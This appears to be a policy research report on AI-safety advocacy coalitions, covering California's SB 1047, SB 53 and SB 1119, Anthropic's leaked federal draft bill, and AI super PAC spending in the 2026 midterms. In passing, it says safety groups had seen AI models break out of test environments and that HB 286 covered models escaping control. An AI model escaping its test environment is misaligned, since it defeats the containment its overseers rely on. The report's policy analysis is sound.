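An ally seems to have more effect on a bill's text if it joins while the bill is still being drafted. Economic Security California Action was there from the start and got CalCompute included. Most of the children's groups joined SB 53 after Wiener had settled on a disclosure bill about catastrophic risk, and they don't appear to have asked for anything else. Anthropic came late to SB 1047 and still won several changes, but it could offer a frontier developer's word that the rules were workable, which few other allies could.

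## Which alliances lasted, and which broke?

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. Fourteen months later, the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation had sponsored SB 1047, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Other allies from the same campaigns were still working together, and a few had simply stopped appearing.

### A test of durability

An ally lasts if it takes the same side in the next fight over the same issue and puts effort into it. Sponsoring a bill, buying advertisements, writing a separate letter and recruiting other signatories all take effort. Signing a joint letter takes very little, so it shows which side a group chose but not how much it cared. The issue has to be the same because many groups care whether states can pass AI laws but have no interest in frontier models.

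Most of SB 1047's early supporters were missing from SB 53's list, but that doesn't necessarily mean they fell out with the coalition. Many were start-ups that may never have been asked to sign again.

Political scientists have studied why groups form coalitions more than why they leave them. Levi and Murphy (2006), in *Coalitions of Contention*, compared successful and failed attempts to build coalitions for the 1999 protests in Seattle against the World Trade Organization. They found that groups needed common interests and a common way of describing the problem, but that these weren't enough. The groups' representatives also had to expect a benefit from pooling resources, and they had to be able to make credible promises to deliver what they had offered and to settle disputes.

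Levi and Murphy call a coalition for a single protest an "event coalition". A sign-on letter for one bill is similar, since most signatories promise only their signature. We should expect many to leave after the vote. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) describes political threats as one of the most powerful incentives for forming a coalition. If that is right, a coalition against a threat should form again whenever the threat returns.

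### Allies from 2024 to 2026

The table applies the test to 11 allies. The 2026 column covers the federal frontier bills, mainly the drafts by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. A dash means the ally has no documented position, though it may still have been involved.

| Ally | SB 1047, 2024 | Moratorium, 2025 | SB 53, 2025 | Federal bills, 2026 | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Sponsor | Campaigned against it | Sponsor | Preferred the July version, with reservations | Yes |
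| Economic Security California Action | Sponsor | – | Sponsor | – | Yes, in California |
| SEIU | Supporter | – | Supporter | Signed a letter against the June draft | Yes, with little visible effort |
| ParentsTogether Action | Wrote its own letter | – | Supporter | – | Yes |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | – | Organised opponents | – | Advertised against the June draft | Yes, against preemption |
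| Public Citizen | – | Opposed it | – | Signed a letter against the June draft | Yes, against preemption |
| SAG-AFTRA | Wrote its own letter | Signed a letter against it | Not on the September list | – | Not on frontier bills |
| Center for AI Safety | Sponsor, through its Action Fund | – | Not a sponsor | – | Moved to other campaigns |
| Elon Musk | Endorsed it | – | – | – | No sign of it |
| Common Sense Media | – | Objected to the compromise | Supporter | – | Split with allies on chatbots, then rejoined them |
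| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then leaned in favour | Opposed it | Supporter | Circulated its own bill | Many safety advocates turned against it |

Encode and Economic Security California Action have the clearest lasting alliance. They sponsored both of Scott Wiener's frontier AI bills, and sponsoring a bill takes work. They may need each other again soon, because the Legislature still has to fund CalCompute.

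SEIU kept taking the same side, but the only evidence is its name on lists of supporters. ParentsTogether Action did more, later helping to organise the parents' letter for New York's RAISE Act. Its main cause is families rather than catastrophic risk, which makes it a good example of an unusual ally that lasted.

The coalition against preemption has re-formed most often, opposing the moratorium in the summer of 2025, its return in the defence bill that November, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft in June 2026. By then, according to the Washington Examiner, the draft's opponents included industry groups as well as labour and civil society. More than 130 organisations signed each of the letters against the moratorium and the June draft, though not necessarily the same ones. Members also leave when a bill's sponsors meet their objections, as Public Knowledge did over the FRONTIER Act.

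### Three prominent supporters of SB 1047

SAG-AFTRA remained active on AI, but mostly on its own issues, such as training data and the NO FAKES Act. SB 53 had no provisions specifically for performers, and the union was not among the three labour bodies on the Assembly committee's list. In 2024 the union had called SB 1047 a matter of public safety. That argument also applied to SB 53, so the union's support for frontier rules may have depended on the attention SB 1047 attracted in Hollywood.

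The Center for AI Safety moved from sponsoring a state bill to building public pressure. Its leaders helped create Humans First, and it organised the November statement about Anthropic. By the test, it left the California coalition but stayed active in the wider cause.

Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 on X in August 2024, although his company xAI would probably have had to comply with it. xAI had not backed SB 53 when Anthropic endorsed it a year later. Musk's post had taken little effort, and he had not promised further support.

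### Common Sense Media's deal with OpenAI

Common Sense Media and OpenAI had been on opposite sides of AB 1064, the chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed in October 2025. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, Common Sense Media blamed the industry and promised to bring back a stronger bill in 2026.

The group also proposed a ballot measure, which would let California's voters pass similar rules without the Legislature or the governor. In December OpenAI proposed a rival measure that mostly repeated SB 243, the weaker chatbot law. CalMatters reported that under both texts, the measure with more votes would win.

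On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their two California ballot measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages, submit to independent audits, and stop chatbots from simulating romance with children. Common Sense Media gave up its proposed ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. It also gave up families' right to sue, as Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported.

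Both sides explained what they gained from the alliance. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust mattered for the company's "societal license to be able to operate" (KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*). Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, said he would use whatever strategy got protections for children into law. The group's announcement, Common Sense Media (2026), called the merged text the group's own work and the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country.

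Two former partners, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, wrote to lawmakers that the ballot measure would exempt AI companies from existing state protections. John Bennett of CITED complained that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out the advocates who had been lobbying together, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. Bennett was also puzzled that the measure started from a compromise, since campaigners usually propose a very strong one to bargain with the Legislature.

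OpenAI then paused the campaign without withdrawing the measure. More than two dozen organisations, including Encode and the Center for Humane Technology, asked it to withdraw completely. Decrypt's *Coalition Urges OpenAI to Scrap AI Ballot Measure Over Child Safety Concerns* sets out their objections:

- The measure defined severe harm as physical injury tied to suicide or violence, which left out much of the damage to mental health.
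- Parents and children could not have sued under it.
- Its rules on encrypted data might have kept chat logs out of court, where families had used them as evidence.
- Lawmakers would have needed a two-thirds vote to change it.

Adam Billen of Encode told Decrypt that OpenAI alone controlled the measure and had $10 million in its campaign committee. He thought the company was keeping the measure as a threat so that legislators would write a bill it liked.

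Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted work on the measure, and the Legislature took over. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for a 1 July hearing, describes the bill as an attempt to build on the measure's framework. It lists Common Sense Media, Encode and CITED among the supporters. Encode also wanted a stronger bill, as did Children Now, and the Children's Advocacy Institute would support it only with amendments.

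The final law gave the critics much of what they had asked for. Families can sue over several kinds of violation, according to *A Victory for Children* (Office of Senator Steve Padilla), and lawmakers can amend the law like any other statute. The July version had also covered severe psychological harm. OpenAI (2026) told Newsom in a letter on 28 August that it strongly supported the bill, and the Legislature passed it 39 to 0 and 64 to 4.

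OpenAI had fought AB 1064 but ended up supporting a law with audits and lawsuits, and lawmakers built on the measure's text. Steyer could therefore argue that the deal worked. But the measure did not provide for lawsuits by families, which other groups demanded. OpenAI also had its own reasons to change course. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's move from opposing state AI laws to helping write them, with tense negotiations over SB 1119.

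The old alliance survived, in that Common Sense Media and its critics supported the same bill within six months of the deal. The bill's list of supporters doesn't show whether those critics would now trust Steyer to negotiate for them.

### Anthropic's break with safety advocates

Anthropic was a useful but demanding ally on the California bills, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the moratorium in *The New York Times* in June 2025. In June 2026, the company asked Congress not to block state AI rules unless it also passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. It also wanted independent safety tests for the most powerful models. Most safety groups could have agreed with both requests.

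On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sending to congressional offices. The draft would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026)). Officials would have had to prove this to a court. The draft would not have required licences for the outside evaluators who checked models, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require government licences.

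The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). It did not say how much state law it was willing to let the bill override. Groups that had spent two years defending state laws cared more about that than about the drafting error.

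Stanciuc quotes a description of safety advocates as "viscerally angry". Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, was among the critics. Hashim argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model, and that passing a weak law could prevent a stronger one later. In *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) described Anthropic, long seen as the safety-minded developer, as being on the defensive.

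Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language. He said a few congressional offices had wanted to see such a text, and that it did not include everything Anthropic hoped would become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that people who circulate a bill are showing what they would settle for, and that an opening offer this weak could also weaken the final compromise. This argument is persuasive if legislators treat the draft as a starting point, but less so if they already had the FRONTIER Act in front of them, as they did in October.

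Anthropic's position may have changed less than its critics' did. In 2024 it asked California to allow enforcement before any harm had occurred only in a few cases, including an imminent catastrophic risk. The leaked draft has a similar standard. Meanwhile, safety groups had seen models break out of test environments, and members of Congress were discussing government approval before release. Anthropic and the safety groups agreed enough to support SB 53, a disclosure law, but not enough to support the same law on blocking models. Anthropic's critics could reply that the company had seen the same events and should have asked for more too.

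The statement of 18 November criticised the company rather than its bill. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They published the statement the day before Anthropic's shares began trading.

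The signatories included Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had supported SB 53 alongside Anthropic. Others wanted AI to develop faster and had never been the company's allies on safety laws. We therefore can't infer from the number of signatures how many of SB 53's supporters had turned against Anthropic. Some of those supporters could also sign the statement and still welcome Anthropic's support for a bill they liked.

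### Why did some alliances hold?

A common opponent best explains the coalition against preemption. Its members regrouped each time Congress took up the idea, as Van Dyke and Amos's work suggests they would, and they never had to agree on much else. Encode and Economic Security California Action were trying to pass a law, so a common opponent doesn't explain why they stayed together.

Encode wanted safety rules and Economic Security California Action wanted a public computing cluster, and one bill could contain both. Their alliance fits better with the idea that alliances last when the allies' demands don't conflict. In both alliances that broke, the allies wanted different versions of the same provision. Common Sense Media and Encode each wanted chatbot rules for children, but a measure can have only one definition of harm. Anthropic and the safety groups both wanted a federal law on catastrophic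 risk, but it can set only one standard for blocking a model. This limited evidence suggests that groups with the same cause had more to disagree about than groups with different causes.

However, compatible demands don't give an ally a reason to come back. SAG-AFTRA wanted nothing that conflicted with SB 53, but it still seems to have stayed out. This is consistent with Levi and Murphy's finding that partners need to expect some benefit from working together.

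The effect of repeated joint work is harder to judge. Encode and Common Sense Media supported each other's bills in 2025, but Common Sense Media still negotiated alone a few months later. Their earlier cooperation may have made it easier for them to support SB 1119 together afterwards. But groups that agree tend to work together anyway, so a long record of cooperation could result from a good alliance rather than cause it.

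Side deals explain the quarrel over the ballot measure well. OpenAI offered Common Sense Media an end to the company's opposition, which the group's partners could not provide. Marsha Blackburn's short-lived compromise with Ted Cruz in 2025 was also meant to protect only some of the partners' laws. These coalitions lacked what Levi and Murphy call a credible commitment. There is no public sign that Common Sense Media had promised to consult anyone before talking to OpenAI. Partners could ask each other for that promise at the start, although it would be hard to enforce. Side deals don't explain the break with Anthropic, since no outsider lured it away.

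The public record isn't complete enough to test properly whether funding helps alliances last. The Center for AI Safety lent money to Humans First, which still became a purely conservative group within months, but similar details are missing for most of the other groups. Two organisations that share a donor might also look like independent allies.

Eleven allies and two breaks are too few to tell these explanations apart. The allies also aren't independent of each other, since Encode probably recruited several of the children's groups. The count includes only breaks that reporters noticed, so it would miss a group that quietly stopped answering emails.

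The new Congress will be a better test in 2027, because Democrats will be able to stop a preemption bill on their own. If the threat of preemption held the opponents together, many of them should lose interest in AI bills. If working together created lasting ties, the same groups should start supporting a federal law together.

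## What are the risks of relying on unusual allies?

An alliance can cause problems even if every member stays. Critics argue that unusual allies change what AI safety organisations ask for, and that safety funders created some of these allies. They also argue that advocates lose credibility by campaigning on other people's concerns, and that a larger coalition makes the industry fight harder.

### Do the aims drift?

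After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked whether people worried about existential risk should join "a popular front for an Omnibus AI Bill". The bill would have kept SB 1047's rules and added others on disinformation, AI ethics and the concerns of unions and actors. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, hoped they would not join. Astral Codex Ten quotes both.

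Ball thought that a movement takes on the aims of the people who join it. In his view, many of the actors who had backed SB 1047 knew little about catastrophic risk and supported the bill because they disliked AI. He argued that if safety advocates teamed up with them, and with unions and campaigners against disinformation, AI safety would become "just another generic left-wing cause" and lose the technology optimists he considered its natural friends. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills on subjects such as audits, whistleblowers and transparency.

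Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, partly defended broad coalitions. He argued that allies don't have to agree on everything, pointing out that the United States and its European allies worked with socialists to defeat the Nazis and remained capitalist democracies. He also doubted that Ball's alternative would work. SB 1047's supporters had already weakened the bill greatly without winning over the technology industry, so he wanted evidence that some opponents would accept an even weaker one. Without that evidence, he thought safety advocates should take whichever side's offer was better.

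Both men were partly right about SB 53. It was close to the narrow kind of bill Ball had proposed, and some business associations softened their opposition. But unions and children's groups also supported it without turning it into an omnibus bill, so advocates didn't have to choose between a narrow bill and a broad coalition.

The safety organisations' priorities don't seem to have changed much since then either. In *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a dispute among advocates that November, which was still about catastrophic risk. Some wanted to persuade developers to stop advancing AI, while others wanted the most responsible developers to stay ahead.

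Ball's forecast seems to fit the wider public movement better. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) called the winners "those united in opposition" to data centres, AI and technology oligarchs. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Such moratoriums might slow AI development but would not require anyone to test a model.

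Opposition to data centres often starts with electricity bills or a particular building site. Safety groups did not create most of it, but some have joined it. Humans First, which leaders of the Center for AI Safety helped to found, has protested against data centres. Teachers' unions and AI company employees fund Guardrails Alliance, which campaigned against candidates backed by the industry. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) classes Guardrails Alliance as populist because its supporters think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself, but Transformer's spending tracker lists it under "pro-safety". A legislator who hears that pro-safety groups did well may not know whether those groups want to test frontier models, stop data centres or weaken AI companies.

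### Are the alliances manufactured?

This objection is about what a Republican legislator can learn from conservative support for an AI bill:

1. The legislator treats such support as a sign that conservatives want the bill.
2. AI safety organisations paid for or organised some of it.
3. The legislator therefore overestimates how many conservatives want the bill.

Most of the evidence comes from the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), which used public records to trace the work of Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, two sponsors of SB 53, in three Republican-led states. In Nebraska, both groups hired lobbyists from the same law firm in early January 2026, days before a Republican introduced a bill requiring safety plans. They spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there by mid-March. In Utah, Encode AI gave $10,000 to Doug Fiefia's campaign the month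 he introduced HB 286. In Tennessee, both groups registered lobbyists before two Republicans introduced a similar bill, and the groups also ran a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety.

Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket* makes a harsher accusation, that left-wing activists "use children to smuggle AI regulation into red states". The account is hostile and includes no replies from the groups. It dates the $10,000 cheque to 14 January, five days before Fiefia introduced his bill, and reports that the Secure AI Project hired a former Republican Speaker of the Utah House as a lobbyist. It also attributes a favourable Utah poll to the Secure AI Project, whereas the Examiner reports that Encode AI commissioned one. These may be different polls, but either way, a poll commissioned by a bill's supporters is weak evidence of public opinion.

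The groups did not dispute the payments in their replies to the Examiner. Adam Billen of Encode AI said the group was nonpartisan and worked with policymakers from both parties. The Secure AI Project said it was proud to support legislators from both parties, and that elected officials often approached it first. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the grant-maker of the Democratic donor Dustin Moskovitz, but this does not prove that the grant-maker has funded the project.

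Some of this money was publicly known from the start, and some is still hard to trace. The same is true of the larger political funds on both sides.

| Money | What is public | What is hidden or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Encode AI's gift to Fiefia | The amount and the recipient | Whether it affected his decisions |
| Lobbying in Nebraska | The groups, the law firm and the approximate total | The Secure AI Project's donors |
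| Humans First | A loan from the Center for AI Safety, which Transformer reported | Its early website did not name its funders, according to Dossier |
| Public First Action, a pro-safety nonprofit | Anthropic's gifts, which the company announced | The other donors |
| Leading the Future, an industry-funded network | Its large donors | More than $30 million that it routed through new Delaware companies |

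The last item comes from an investigation by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that the payments broke federal disclosure rules, and the network did not respond to The Intercept.

Encode AI was probably supporting a legislator who already agreed with it, not buying HB 286, because AI experts and child-safety groups had helped shape the bill before Fiefia introduced it. The gift to him still gave opponents an obvious line of attack. The claim of smuggling is weaker, because the bill openly covered weapons, cyberattacks and models escaping control.

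Steve Bannon was fighting the moratorium before Humans First existed, so safety funders did not invent the conservatives' views either. Fiefia won his Senate primary easily after defying the White House, a result that Encode AI highlighted. Even Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center, whom the Examiner quotes to urge scepticism, wrote that there is "nothing inherently wrong" with conservative groups taking liberal money.

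Donor money makes the allies' support less independent. Two groups that hire the same law firm to promote similar bills should count as little more than one endorsement. A donor can also decide which conservatives have the staff and advertising to be heard. Legislators cannot judge how independent a group's support is if the group hides its donors, so it is fair to criticise the Secure AI Project for not naming its donors.

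Critics can also misjudge which side a group is on. Gage calls the Alliance for a Better Future "pro-AI" and an ally of Leading the Future, and reports that it spent about $2 million on three Republican Senate candidates, all of whom lost. But the alliance had praised the FRONTIER Act, and one of those candidates, Susan Collins, had cosponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium.

### Which harms should advocates stress?

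Some advocates mainly fear human extinction but campaign on chatbots and children because these subjects win support. Opponents can easily find what these advocates say elsewhere. A legislator who learns that their main concern is different may wonder what else the advocates have left out, and a parents' group may feel used. According to this argument, the tactic wins supporters now but makes advocates less believable when they warn about a catastrophe.

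The case for leading with present harms is that they get people to act. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a research organisation, published a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different AI harms, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act on each. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores are relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act against extinction. The results might differ in the United States.

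Present harms are also easier to connect to what voters already care about. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that AI fed into voters' concerns about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. In almost half of the key battleground races, the House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its public messaging guidance. A candidate can promise to stop a local data centre or its developer's tax break, but can't easily explain how a safety framework would prevent a pandemic.

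Those who want to talk openly about extinction can reply that many Americans already take it seriously. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". A campaign advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of extinction. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for Senate, called AI "the existential crisis of our time" and proposed banning superintelligence. He beat his Republican opponent, although it was a very good year for Democrats.

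The poll and the British trial can both be right, because people may believe that AI could kill everyone and still see nothing they could do about it. If so, advocates could achieve more by naming a specific bill than by hiding their main concern.

Openness can also help keep allies in the coalition after they get what they wanted. If a developer agrees to pay for its own electricity, people who joined over their bills may leave. Those who have also heard the case for testing models have some reason to stay.

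Talking about extinction need not drive away allies with other concerns. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms.

Which concern advocates raise first matters less than whether the bill addresses the harm they advertise. HB 286 included child protection plans, so its supporters could honestly campaign on children's safety, but telling parents that SB 53 would protect children from companion chatbots would have been misleading. There is little evidence so far that leading with present harms has hurt advocates' credibility, since the loudest complaints come from people who already opposed the bills.

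### Do allies provoke organised opposition?

Another worry is that a broad coalition makes AI laws more likely to pass, which gives companies more reason to spend money fighting them. If companies can outspend the coalition, safety advocates could end up worse off than with a smaller, less threatening campaign.

The main test of this has been super PACs, election funds that can take donations of any size but cannot give the money to candidates' campaigns. One super PAC, Leading the Future, launched with about $100 million in August 2025, a month after the Senate removed the moratorium. It supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also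 among the largest donors.

Leading the Future's launch date fits the idea that the coalition provoked the industry, but the group also had a model to copy. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, compares it to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections to punish opponents and reward allies. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* predicted that industry funds would attack congressional candidates Alex Bores and Scott Wiener to show that backing AI safety legislation was "a death sentence". Both were known for bills on frontier AI, which the industry would probably have fought even without parents or actors in the coalition.

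The AI industry was also divided. Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* describes how two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want stronger AI rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, according to Gage. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the group from spending this money on elections, although a gift for other work can free up a group's other funds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million himself. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the researcher Molly White says the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

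According to an article on Rep. Lieu's official website, both networks support some safeguards, including for children, and differ most over preemption. In the autumn, Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

### Who won in the midterms?

Groups that want stronger AI rules outspent the industry, by Gage's count. Of the $72.3 million that AI super PACs spent, $44.4 million came from these groups and $27.9 million from the industry side. Stan gives a total of $79 million from a different tracker. Counts can differ a lot even for one race. Leading the Future's network spent $3.2 million in South Carolina's Senate race according to federal records, but $4.8 million according to press reports.

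| Network | Side | General election record, according to Gage |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Industry | Lost three competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Safety | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Safety, populist | All six candidates it opposed lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Safety, populist | All five candidates it opposed lost |

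The most expensive race was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June. Industry-backed Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had cosponsored the same law, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks may well have made him better known, but $15 million in supportive spending would have done so too. Encode campaigns for frontier bills and has a reason to portray the attacks as a failure. Public First spent almost twice as much as its opponent and still lost, so the race is weak evidence that either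 side's money decided the result.

After the primary, Leading the Future avoided most close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest bet, the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Wiener, whom Public First supported, won his House race in San Francisco.

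White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that win-loss totals can mislead. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The safety side's totals need similar care. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance both opposed the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so their 11 successes involved only ten candidates. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

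A candidate's party predicted the results much better than AI money did. Gage names four Democrats backed by Public First in the general election, and all four won. Of the five Republicans it backed, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. In Florida's 25th District, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat a Republican backed by Public First.

It is also hard to tell how much voters cared about AI. In an exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in an October poll, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as their most important issue. The questions measure different things, and a voter can care about AI without choosing a candidate because of it.

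Even so, Hashim expects the results to make members of Congress less afraid of the industry's super PACs and therefore more willing to support strong rules. Leading the Future was already in trouble before the election. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the group raised nothing in the third quarter and that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after complaints from OpenAI staff. But it ended the campaign with more than $20 million and plans to return in 2028.

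A more immediate danger for the safety groups is that AI regulation becomes a Democratic cause. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry, while Public First's attempt to elect sympathetic Republicans mostly failed. A bill still needs Republican votes in the Senate, though some Republicans may see a reason to compete with Democrats on the issue. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Spicer (2026) urged the party to pass AI safety legislation before the next presidential election.
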